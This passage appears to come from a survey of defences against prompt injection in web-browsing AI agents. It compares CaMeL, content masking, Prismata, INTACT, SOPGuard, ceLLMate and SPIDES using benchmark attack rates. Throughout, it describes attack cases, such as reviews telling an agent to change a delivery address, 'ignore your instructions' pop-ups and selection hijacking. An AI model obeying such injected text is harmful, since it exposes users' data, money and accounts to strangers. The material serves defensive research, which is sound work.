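Lowering the success rate of attacks still reduces harm. If the number of attacks and the damage from each stay the same, Anthropic's improved safeguards would prevent more than 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5, since they lowered the rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. OpenAI similarly expects its training loop to make attacks more expensive and so reduce the risk to users. David C adds that an attacker will probably need several tries, and that a developer who logs failed actions may notice the early ones.

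Vardanyan accepts that detectors lower the chance of a successful attack, but considers even a very small failure rate unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or a company's internal software. The acceptable rate depends on the possible loss. A headphone buyer might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that a dishonest review sways the agent's recommendation, but a company whose agent reads thousands of outside emails a day could not accept the same chance that an email makes the agent forward confidential files.

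## Separating the site's own content from what others wrote

Markers, training and detectors all depend on a model to distinguish sentences in a review from instructions to follow. Another group of defences keeps strangers' text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, so it matters much less how persuasive the text is. This requires first sorting the page by author, using a method that the attacker's text cannot influence.

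### One model to plan and another to read

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) described an assistant with access to its owner's email. The owner might ask it to turn a message into a to-do list, but a stranger could also send a message with instructions to delete everything. Willison proposed dividing the work between two language models. The first plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code carries results between them, so the first model can refer to "the summary of this email" without seeing the summary.

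For the headphone buyer, the planner could decide in advance to fetch the reviews, have the quarantined model score each one for comfort, and buy the pair with the best average. The quarantined model would read the sentence about the delivery address and might even follow it, but it can only return a score.

This arrangement protects the plan, but an attacker may still be able to change the values in it. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes could potentially redirect the document to someone else. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) checks for this, and Willison welcomed it partly because it addressed a flaw in his design.

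In CaMeL, a model converts the request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it, labelling each value with its source. Before every step, the interpreter checks whether a policy allows data from that source to go where the program is about to send it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that either permits email or blocks it. If the sandbox permits email, a plausible message can still carry confidential data to an attacker, whereas CaMeL can stop that message and let others through. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

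### Planning before the agent has seen the page

CaMeL's planner can plan without seeing untrusted content because its tools have informative names and inputs, such as a function that sends an email to a given recipient. A browser's "click" has no fixed meaning, so an agent has to read the page to find out what a click would do. Villa and colleagues call this the "web entanglement problem". The page's structure determines what an action means, but it is mixed with text that an attacker may have written, so an agent that reads the structure is also exposed to that text.

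*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole program before it sees anything, including steps such as "click the Buy button". While the program runs, a quarantined model finds the button on the screen. An attacker therefore can't add a step but, as Piet and colleagues point out, can still try to mislead the model that finds the button. If an advertisement in the headphone shop contained a picture of a Buy button, the click might land on the advertisement even though the program had not changed. The planner also has to foresee every screen it will need.

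Piet and colleagues propose a program that calls a site's documented functions instead of clicking, which avoids this search for buttons. The 19% of WebArena tasks that a fixed program couldn't do alone needed only a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to summarise reviews. None required the agent to make a new plan after reading the site. This may be partly because WebArena's tasks have definite goals. An agent told to open an email from the user's boss and follow its instructions can't plan ahead, because the email contains the task.

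Several of these researchers then helped to build Baya, a working agent of this kind. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, the team first had to write a complete set of functions for each test site by hand. The sites' documentation was often misleading. For example, the test shop's instructions for adding a product to the basket listed choices such as size as optional, but an order for shoes fails without a size. Where a site had no suitable function, the team wrote a script that operated the page through Playwright.

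A coding model then writes a program for the user's task and tests it on mock data, without access to the live site. If the program fails on the live site, the model receives only a restricted description of the error, because a full error message could contain an attacker's text.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate on WASP | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s |
| Step-by-step agent with browser and site functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s |
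| Step-by-step agent with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s |

The completion rates cover 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena. Baya was both the safest agent and the most capable, which is unusual for a defence. Part of its lead came from the functions the researchers had written, since these also helped the step-by-step agent. The main drawback is the preparation, which someone would have to repeat for every site and update as the site changed. As in the design by Piet and colleagues, dishonest reviews can still change values inside the program.

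### Masking untrusted content

An agent that keeps looking at the page as it works doesn't need a set of functions for each site. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, by Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, describes a way to do this without showing the agent any text by strangers. Code running in the page replaces each untrusted element with a labelled placeholder, and the agent sees the result. On the headphone page, it would see roughly this:

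```
Studio headphones
£60.00
id: review:1
Card ending 2210
[Buy]
```

This doesn't affect a user who only wants to buy the headphones. If the user asks whether they are comfortable, the agent sends a question about `review:1` to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer. The answer can be yes or no, a whole number or decimal between a minimum and maximum that the agent must set, a date, or a choice from a list of at most ten options. The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. The code discards the reasoning and passes on the answer only if it matches the specified type. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element, and its instructions forbid it to extract text letter by letter.

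The reviewer's sentence might persuade the quarantined model to answer "no" when the rest of the review is favourable, but that "no" is the worst that can reach the agent. This channel can't carry an address or an instruction to open the account settings.

#### What masking costs

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each, half of which required untrusted content. They ran the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, but the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

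On a working copy of GitLab, agents with masking solved most of 41 kinds of task. They declared four kinds unsolvable because the answer was free text written by someone else, such as the names of a project's main contributors. The agent can request such text from the quarantined model, but the user must approve it before the agent sees it. With this option, the agents did as well as they had without masking, but the protection then depends on the user reading the text carefully. In the headphone shop, a question such as "What do buyers complain about?" would need this approval.

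Baya's developers also tested masking on GitLab tasks. The agent with masking completed 75.3% of them, 17.6 percentage points less than Baya. Masking takes much less preparation, however. Nikolić and colleagues marked all the untrusted content on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand with only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site.

#### Attacks and one wrong label

For a security test on GitLab, the researchers started with WASP's attacks but found that these no longer worked on recent models. They therefore rewrote them, and used a second model to revise some of them over several rounds. They paired the attacks with the modified WASP task described earlier, which the agent can't complete without reading the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 then gave these results:

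| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 |
| Warning in the prompt | 8% ± 8 |
| Masking | 0% |
| Masking, with the attacked element labelled as trusted by mistake | 6% ± 5 |

With only 12 attacker goals, a result of zero would mean little on its own. The design is better evidence, since the agent never receives the text. This holds only if every label is right, as the last row shows. After a single labeling mistake in the wrong place, masking did about as well as a warning. Nikolić and colleagues suspect that it did no worse because their agent's instructions also warn about malicious content on webpages. Protection for the mislabeled element therefore depended on the model's own resistance, as it did for the defenses in the previous section.

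#### Labels from a page without its text

In the main tests, the researchers assume the site's owner supplies the labels. The headphone shop's owner knows which part of the page displays reviews and could label it once for all products. Most owners have not done so, and an ordinary language model can't safely do it for them, because an attacker could use a review to tell the model that the review is trustworthy.

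Nikolić and colleagues avoided this by removing the text first. Their program replaces each piece of text with its length and hides image descriptions and the parts of links that users can write. It keeps the tags, class names and nesting. The model's input then shows that the page has an element of the class "review" with a paragraph inside, but not what the paragraph contains. The model returns CSS selectors for the untrusted parts, and the program prompts it in two further rounds for any it missed.

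The researchers compared the results with their own labels, grouping elements by tag and class. The percentages below are calculated from their published figures.

| Website | Untrusted groups the model missed | Masked groups that were in fact trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0% | 1% |
| Booking.com | 7% | 17% |
| GitLab | 11% | 21% |

Booking.com was difficult because many of its class names are meaningless strings of characters. These results are good for a model that can't read the page, and they make masking possible on sites whose owners have done nothing to support it. But if the model misses one untrusted group in ten on a site, masking can't guarantee security there, since an attacker can look for a place the labels don't cover.

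#### Selection hijacking

Even with perfect labels, an attacker may be able to make the agent choose the wrong item from a list. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking. The agent carries out the user's task as intended, but on an item that belongs to the attacker.

In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". Project names are untrusted, so the agent sees only a list of placeholders. It uses the quarantined model to check each one in turn and acts on the first match. If the quarantined model wrongly matches an attacker's project earlier in the list, the colleague gets access to that project instead. In another example, the agent gives a stranger with a similar username access to the user's project.

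The researchers found these cases by assuming the attacker could dictate every answer from the quarantined model. They did not show that a real project name or username can dictate those answers, and the attacker would also have to guess the user's task. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

Selection hijacking is a form of data injection, and shopping offers many opportunities for it. On a marketplace where sellers write the product titles, an agent looking for the Studio headphones would have to ask the quarantined model which masked title matches, and a dishonest seller would need to cause only one wrong answer. An average of many reviews would be harder to distort, because the quarantined model handles each question separately, and an instruction in one review can't affect its reading of the others.

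### Prismata

Villa and colleagues' defence, Prismata, needs no labels from the site's owner and restricts what the agent can do as well as what it can read. It relies on the position of each element in the DOM. In the shop's HTML, the path from the root of the tree to the Buy button runs through the `main` element with the class "product". The review is in a separate branch, so a model can use this path to judge what the button is for without reading the review.

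Prismata processes a page in four steps before the agent sees it.

1. A model that receives only the user's task decides which content the task needs from the four sources described earlier: developers, users, hosted parties and external parties.
2. For each link, button and form field, another model receives the task, the control and the elements above it in the tree. It decides whether the task requires this control. Villa and colleagues call this step the action gate.
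3. A model works down each path from the root and labels one element at a time by author, without seeing what comes below. When it reaches a sign of other people's content, such as the class name "review", everything under that element gets the same label unread.
4. Ordinary code removes content the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted content read-only, and rejects any action on a control that the agent may not use.

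An element's label can't give it more privilege than the element that contains it, so nothing inside the review can have more rights than the review itself, whatever text it contains. Villa and colleagues took this rule from K. J. Biba's 1977 model for protecting the integrity of computer systems. If the second and third steps give a control different permissions, the lower permission applies.

For a user who has already chosen the headphones, Prismata would delete the review. If the user wants the best-reviewed pair, the review stays in the prompt as read-only text, so the agent reads the sentence about the delivery address. It may decide to open the account settings, but the action gate should have disabled that link because buying headphones doesn't require it. The checkout page is harder to protect because an address field there could well count as part of the purchase, and the agent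 could then enter the reviewer's address. Masking would prevent this because the agent would never see the sentence. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that Prismata doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires.

#### The survey of real pages

The argument for Prismata assumes that untrusted content rarely lies on the path to a control the agent can click or fill in, and that when it does, there is usually an earlier sign of untrusted content. To check this, Villa and colleagues took one archived page from each of 2,832 popular domains (they write "more than 1,500 sites" in their introduction) and added an equal number of pages from Mind2Web. They found 90,408 paths to untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) led on to such a control, and 94 of those had no earlier sign.

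The researchers express the remaining risk as 0.1% of all paths, a figure that is small partly because most paths end in plain text that nobody can click. Among the paths that lead to a control, 8.7% had no warning sign. Most of these 94 controls were ordinary links, which should do no harm on a site where following a link only displays a page. The other 15 were buttons, fields and similar controls. Language models did most of the annotation, so all of these counts are estimates.

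#### Prismata under attack

In the main test, GPT-5.4 mini carried out WebArena tasks while facing pop-ups designed to lure it to a malicious site. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content, for example by clicking it.

| Pop-up | Attack success rate without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
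| Claims the task is finished | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |

Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it. The loss of 3.3 percentage points is about a ninth of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

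Pop-ups are an easy case for Prismata because no WebArena task needs them and the code can delete them. A hostile review in a task that depends on reviews would be a better test of the action gate. The closest test was a WASP attack that tries to change the email address on the user's account. It succeeded only once in 42 attempts without Prismata, so the absence of successes with Prismata shows very little. In a smaller test with adaptive attacks on 20 tasks, the pop-ups succeeded between 65% and 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it.

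To check the labels' accuracy, a security expert labelled 20 pages by hand, which took about an hour per page. For every model tested, the expert would also have allowed at least 93% of the elements that Prismata left available. The most cautious model, GPT-5.4 nano, reached almost 99% but withheld about one in six elements that the expert would have allowed. Villa and colleagues point out that such an average can hide a mistake on the one button that matters to an attacker.

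These judgements require many calls to language models. On a set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused earlier labels wherever a page's structure had not changed. Model requests took about two and a half times as long in total.

### INTACT

Masking and Prismata identify untrusted content from labels or from clues in the page's markup. Iqbal objects that neither records who wrote an element. If an outside company's script adds a paragraph to the headphone page, the paragraph is treated as the shop's own unless a label or class name identifies it as outside content. The shop's owner can't reliably label such content in advance, because scripts create it while the page runs.

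His system, INTACT, adds a script that runs before the page's own scripts start. The added script intercepts the browser functions for creating and changing elements and notes which script called them. INTACT then builds a record of every element, listing what created it, what changed it, and which actions it allows. For example, a button can be clicked and a text field can be filled in, but an ordinary paragraph allows neither.

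The browser's standard attribution credited 10.0% of the elements on an average page to third parties, whereas INTACT's records credited 22.7%. The elements that the browser wrongly assigned to the site were often functional, and included 90% of third-party text fields and 92% of third-party elements that can submit a form.

#### One element at a time

INTACT leaves untrusted content visible to the agent but prevents text in one element from affecting the agent's decision about another. The harness splits the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and a model picks the chunk where it can best do the task. The model then goes through that chunk one element at a time. For each element, it receives the user's request, that element's markup, and a log of the operations it has chosen so far, which omits the text of the elements involved. It then decides whether the task needs the element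 and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option.

In the headphone shop, the model would read the reviewer's sentence only while choosing an action for the review. However strongly the sentence influenced it, the model could only propose an action on the review's own paragraph. The harness would reject that action because a paragraph can't be clicked or filled in. By the time the model reached the Buy button, the review would no longer be in the prompt.

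The harness also prompts the user before it acts on any third-party element. This would not apply to the review, because INTACT attributes everything in the site's own HTML to the site, including customers' text that the shop stores and serves. If the model clicked a link in the review, the harness would not prompt the user. The headphone buyer's protection therefore comes from the isolation of each element. The authorship records add little here, but they are more useful against outside scripts and embedded frames.

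Because the model sees each element in isolation, it can't compare two of them. It could find the Buy button for a named pair of headphones, but it would have difficulty choosing the best-reviewed pair, which requires comparing reviews or ratings.

#### Attacks on a fully persuaded model

In his attack tests on 1,091 pages, Iqbal instructed the model to follow injected instructions, even when they conflicted with the user's task, so that the results would show what a persuaded agent could do. This partly explains why the attack success rate for the conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, was as high as 73.1%. The 12.8% for INTACT hides a large difference between two kinds of attack, shown here with rates calculated from the published counts:

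| The attacker's text asks the agent to | Conventional planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Act on another element, such as a link | 74% | 1.5% |
| Type data from the page into the attacker's own field | 72% | 24% |

The reviewer's request to change the delivery address belongs in the first row, where INTACT did extremely well. In the second row, the target is the attacker's own element, so isolation can't stop the model from acting on it. In most of the attacks that got through, the model only proposed clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

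INTACT's planner never copied the data the attacker wanted, because it had not seen that data when it reached the attacker's field. The conventional planner copied it in 345 of 546 attempts. Iqbal illustrates this with a checkout page where the payment company hides an extra field for the basket's contents in its card form. The conventional planner filled in the extra field, but INTACT's could not.

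The user could still refuse every attack that got through, but how much this helps depends on how often the harness asks about harmless actions. INTACT would have asked the user during 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. Over half of these requests concerned cookie dialogs, and 22 arose because a site served its own content from a second domain. Users who mostly see requests like these may start approving them out of habit.

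#### Tasks, time and money

The 3.7% figure for disrupted tasks comes from plans that the agent never carried out. A language model judged whether the elements in each plan could do what the task required, and on 40 of the 1,091 tasks it rated only the conventional planner's choice suitable. It also rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones, and gave no clear rating for roughly a third of all plans. Isolation could therefore disrupt considerably more than 3.7% of tasks in practice. INTACT also plans one page at a time, and Iqbal did not study attacks that span several pages.

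Planning a page took INTACT a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, and cost $0.0045 instead of $0.0021. Iqbal estimates that deciding on many elements in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds, but he has not built this version.

### Where the labels come from and what they assume

Baya doesn't need labels on the page, because its planner never receives the page and treats everything the site returns as data. The other three defences depend on labels, but a labelling mistake has different consequences in each.

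| Defence | Who supplies the labels | Untrusted content labelled as trusted | Trusted content labelled as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The site's owner, or a model that sees the page without its text | The agent reads the text and can act anywhere on the page | The agent has to ask the quarantined model about it |
| Prismata | Models that see each element and those above it | The agent may read the text, but the action gate still limits its actions | Text or controls the task needs may be missing |
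| INTACT | A record of which script wrote what | The harness acts on that element without asking the user | The user gets an unnecessary request for consent |

Masking protects tasks that involve reviews best when the labels are right, but loses the most protection when they are wrong. INTACT is least affected by labelling errors because it isolates each element from the others whatever its label. For the headphone buyer, masking is best if the shop has labelled its reviews. If it has not, isolation or an action gate is safer than relying on inferred labels alone.

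All three assume that the site is honest, so they would not help on a fake login page like those in the LoginTrap tests, where the attacker controls the whole page. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking on a list of trusted domains and detectors elsewhere. All three also exclude cross-site scripting, since an attacker who can run code in the shop's page can rewrite it, or act on it directly without an agent.

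Each guarantee has further conditions. Prismata's requires the agent to be limited to a fixed list of actions, none of which runs code. Anthropic's Chrome extension could run its own scripts in pages when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it, and an agent with that ability would fall outside the guarantee. INTACT's recording script runs alongside the page's own scripts, which could tamper with it. Iqbal proposes moving the recording script into the browser to prevent this.

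Different labels could also complement each other. The shop's owner knows where the reviews are, which INTACT's records don't show. But the owner may not know that an outside company's script wrote a discount notice, which INTACT can detect. Iqbal suggests that other defences could build on his records of authorship, and Nikolić and colleagues would like websites to mark untrusted content in a standard way. OpenAI has already asked site owners to add ARIA labels so that Atlas can use their pages more reliably, and owners could mark reviews in those labels too.

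## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Labels can be wrong and models still follow some injected text, so developers have to plan for an agent that a page has already misled. Since the harness carries out the agent's actions, it can still block an action or require the user's approval. To do this well, it needs a rule that doesn't rely on the judgement of the model that read the page.

### Why a click is hard to police

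If an agent has purpose-built tools, a developer can ban the email tool or restrict who it can send to. But an agent that works by clicking could use the same command to open a product page, place an order or delete the customer's account on the shop's site. Zverev and colleagues point out that the harness can't predict which will happen, because the page's scripts and the site's server determine the effect.

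An element's markup only partly shows what the element does. Iqbal notes that an ARIA role can turn a plain container into a button, and that scripts define what custom elements do. Screen positions are even less useful. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows clicks only at certain coordinates, which would mean something different on every page. In the paper's early experiments, an agent that could not open a site by its address still reached it by another route.

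Developers have written rules about the site that an action affects, the request it sends to the server, or the information that led to it. The alternative is to have the user approve every click, which would save them little work.

### Limits by site

In December 2025, Google announced Agent Origin Sets for Gemini in Chrome, which define which origins the agent may only read and which it may also act on. A separate model checks the agent's proposed actions. If a user wants to compare headphones and buy a pair, the agent might have read-only access to a review site and full access to the shop. Text on the review site could not then send the agent to the user's bank, because the bank would be in neither set.

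Meng and colleagues consider these two levels of access too coarse. The agent needs full access to the shop to buy the headphones, and the account settings have the same origin. The origin sets would therefore let a misled agent change the delivery address, and only the checking model, which can make mistakes, could stop it.

Some text from outside companies also has the shop's origin. According to Iqbal, Chrome's agent hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task, but text that an outside script writes into the main page passes this check. Hiding frames may also have missed some cases in early 2026, since University of Washington researchers found that Gemini in Chrome could read frames from another origin.

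#### SOPGuard

An agent can also carry information between sites it has permission to use. Its history may contain text from the user's bank when it fills in a form on another site. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often this leads to a leak. The agent first did a task on a page with private information, then visited a second site where an attacker had planted instructions. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

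With GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, handwritten attacks succeeded between 3% and 100% of the time, depending on the two sites. They succeeded 100% of the time for nine of the ten kinds of private page when the second site was an online form, which an attacker can own. Even without an attacker, when a page had another site's page in a frame and the user asked for a summary in a text box, the agent copied private information from the frame every time.

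Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to apply the same-origin policy to the agent itself. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, the harness stores the text with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces new text, such as a summary, the harness asks it which stored texts it used. The new text receives the origins of all of them.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, the harness compares the text's origins with the page's. If any differ, the harness pauses and asks the user.

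The second step is the most difficult. The harness could label each new text with the origin of every page in the history, but the user would get constant warnings after the first change of site. Asking the model which origins a text draws on is more precise. On a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with human labels, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins. But the model has read the attacker's text, so its answers are less independent of the attacker than a browser's ordinary origin check.

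SOPGuard stopped all the leaks in the benchmark. It had no measurable effect on task completion and increased running time by 2% to 6%. However, it would not protect the headphone buyer, because the reviewer's address comes from the shop's page and goes into the shop's own form, so the origins match. SOPGuard would interrupt if the user asked the agent to copy the price into a note-taking site.

### Limits by request

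A click may be ambiguous, but the request that reaches the shop's server is usually not, since the server has to distinguish an order from a change of address. ceLLMate therefore checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends. It relies on an "agent sitemap", a list in which the site's developers give each security-relevant kind of request a name. For the headphone purchase, part of the list and the rules based on it might look like this:

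| Request to the shop | Name in the sitemap | Rule for this task |
|---|---|---|
| GET /basket | ViewBasket | Allow |
| POST /basket | UpdateBasket | Allow |
| POST /order | PlaceOrder | Allow once, up to £60 |
| POST /account/address | ChangeAddress | Block |

The rule for orders includes a count because a price limit alone would let the agent place several orders below it.

Before the task starts, a language model selects rules from a library written by the site's developers or another trusted party. The model receives only the user's request and the library, so text on a page can't influence its choice. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed unless the user changes it.

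Meng and colleagues tested this selection with three models on 209 tasks. The models chose the right rules for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. They had more trouble with values such as a maximum price. On the shopping tasks that included such values, they got both the rules and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping basket.

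ceLLMate's security test used scripts that directly attempted WASP's 12 attacker goals for GitLab, as if the attacker had complete control of the agent. The agent's actual task was to comment on an issue or upvote it, and the rules for that task blocked all 12 attacks. In a separate test, ceLLMate made a series of page visits 7% to 15% slower.

The scripts are a tougher test of the blocking than WASP's original injections, which rarely succeed even without a defence. But every attack in this test needed an action the rules prohibited. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent the misuse of permitted actions. An agent allowed to comment can still post a harmful comment. In the shop, the rules would block a change to the account's address, but if the order form had its own address field, the agent could send the headphones to the reviewer in a permitted order. To prevent this,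 the library would need a rule that checks the order's address.

Someone also has to write the sitemap and update it whenever the site changes. The researchers entered the 51 functions in their GitLab sitemap by hand. If an entry is missing or wrong, the user may have no more protection than before. ceLLMate also rejects requests that don't name a website, so the user could not ask for headphones without saying where to buy them.

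### Information-flow control

Limits by site and by request don't distinguish a headphone order that follows from the user's instructions from an attack in which a stranger's review causes the same order. Information-flow control distinguishes them by labelling data and tracking the labels as a program uses the data. CaMeL does this for agents with purpose-built tools. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, extends the method to clicking and typing in a browser.

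#### Integrity and reader labels

In SPIDES, every piece of page content has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The reader label lists who may receive the content, which can be the user, particular origins or everyone. The user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements on their pages. An unlabelled element inherits from its nearest labelled ancestor. Everything on other origins counts as untrusted and public.

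The headphone shop's owner might label the page like this:

| Element | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, price and Buy button | Trusted | Everyone |
| Customer review | Untrusted | Everyone |
| "Card ending 2210" | Trusted | The user and the shop |

The harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything its main model has seen so far. The context starts as trusted and public. Once the model sees untrusted text, the context becomes untrusted. When the model sees text with a reader label *R*, the context's readers shrink to those who may also read the new text:

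$$R_{\text{context}} \leftarrow R_{\text{context}} \cap R$$

These changes only tighten the label, and nothing the agent does later can loosen it. To avoid tightening it needlessly, the harness hides any text that would do so behind a placeholder. At first, the agent sees roughly this:

```
heading "Studio headphones"
text "£60.00"
text "[var_1]"
text "[var_2]"
button "Buy"
```

The agent can send a placeholder to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another placeholder. The agent can also request the hidden text, which tightens the context label. In Untrusted Content Masking, by contrast, the quarantined model's short answers go straight to the agent, and the harness doesn't track their influence.

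#### Rules for actions

The harness can't determine what a click will do, so on a trusted origin, where the user may have an account, SPIDES treats every click, page visit and form submission as consequential. The harness allows these actions only if both the context and the text the agent would enter are trusted.

Typing into a field without submitting it counts as sending data, and so does any action on an untrusted origin. The harness allows such an action if the context and the text are both trusted. If either is untrusted, the destination *o* must be among the permitted readers of both:

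$$o \in R_{\text{context}} \cap R_{\text{text}}$$

The first condition lets the agent send private information elsewhere on the user's behalf. If no untrusted text has influenced the agent, the harness treats the transfer as one the user wants. When an action breaks these rules, the harness prompts the user to decide. The harness always lets the agent read pages and never lets it run its own code in them.

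#### The headphone purchase

If the user has already chosen the headphones, the agent needs neither placeholder. Its context stays trusted, and it can click Buy without asking.

If the user only wants to know whether the headphones are comfortable, the quarantined model can read the review, and the harness can give the model's answer to the user without showing it to the agent. The answer may still be wrong, but the agent's context stays trusted.

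A request to buy the headphones only if reviewers find them comfortable is harder, because the agent's next action depends on the review. The agent has to see either the review or the quarantined model's answer, and either one makes its context untrusted. From then on, the harness asks the user about every click on the shop's site, including the harmless click on Buy. If the reviewer's sentence persuades the model to change the delivery address, the harness will stop the agent when it tries to open the account settings.

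Suppose the agent has also read the line with the saved card, so only the user and the shop may receive what it knows. It can type the card's digits into the shop's page, but it needs approval to type them into an advertiser's form. If it had read the card line but not the review, the harness would have let it fill in the advertiser's form without approval, assuming the user had asked for it.

#### The test on 28 websites

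Earlier benchmarks did not label individual elements, so Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. The sites include a shop, a social network and a search engine. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between origins, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action, and half to make it disclose private information. The text for these attacks is planted on attackers' own sites, in posts by ordinary users or in frames from outside companies.

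The researchers assumed that an attacker controls whatever a model produces after it reads untrusted text. In the 50 attacks with injected instructions, the harness replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions as soon as the instructions reached the main model. The other six attacks used false data. The researchers could not script these, so they used the models' real responses, which makes these six attacks a milder test.

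The table shows the range of attack success rates across five models, three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra). The overall range without a defence is calculated from the other two columns.

| Defence | All attacks | Injected instructions | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58–96% | 58–98% | 40–80% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 55–77% | 30–50% |
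| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 0% | 43–63% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking looks almost as good as SPIDES overall because only six of the attacks used false data. About half of those succeeded against masking. A version of masking that kept the quarantined model's answers hidden stopped every attack too, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model.

SOPGuard did poorly partly because it was not designed to prevent attacks that stay within one site, as many of these do. In one, a message on the social network led the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard never prompted the user, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES lets the agent type the address into the profile, since both are on the same site, but blocks the click that would publish it.

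SOPGuard also requested approval for harmless transfers. In a task that involved checking a speaker's discount against its price on another site, it did so in all 25 runs, compared with four for SPIDES.

The next table gives approximate task completion rates, calculated from separate published figures for tasks that do and don't depend on hidden text.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES | Untrusted Content Masking |
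|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |

With SPIDES, task completion ranged from 67.1% to 86.1%. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it because hiding documents containing passwords or phishing messages from the main model avoided some refusals. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some of the model's responses to those documents. This improvement would not carry over to models without such classifiers. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

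#### What the zero depends on

The 0% attack success rate depends on correct labels, which the researchers could supply because they had built the websites. On a trusted site, an element is treated as trusted and public unless the operator has labelled it, or an element containing it, otherwise. If the headphone shop forgot to label its reviews, the reviewer's sentence would go into the agent's prompt and the context would remain trusted. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites don't do properly.

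Even when operators apply the reader labels correctly, the labels can't always distinguish an authorised recipient from an unauthorised one on the same site, because they name whole origins. The user's list of trusted origins can also be incomplete. If a user left their bank off the list, SPIDES would treat their balance as public.

The result also depends on the user's decisions. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers approved every request in the ordinary tasks, but in the attacks they simulated an ideal user who rejected every request the attacker had influenced. For attacks with false data, another language model identified those requests. A user who approves everything out of habit would let through any attack that reached an approval request.

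### Asking the user

Browser protections have long relied on a person being present. Browsers ask before a site uses the camera, for example, and display the site's address so the user can check it. Iqbal argues that these protections no longer work as intended when an agent does the browsing. He cites a test in which Comet sometimes bought a watch from a fake shop, using the saved address and card, without asking for confirmation. An agent can ask the user to approve risky steps, but this takes time, and Irshad and colleagues cite research showing that warnings stop working once people are used to them.

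#### Fewer requests

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose comparing defences by counting how often the agent needs human approval. Earlier studies often compared a secured agent that had to work without any approvals with an undefended agent that could take any action. In practice, people supervise undefended agents too. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, normally asks before it uses any tool that does more than read.

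Their main measure is the share of *n* tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{n}$$

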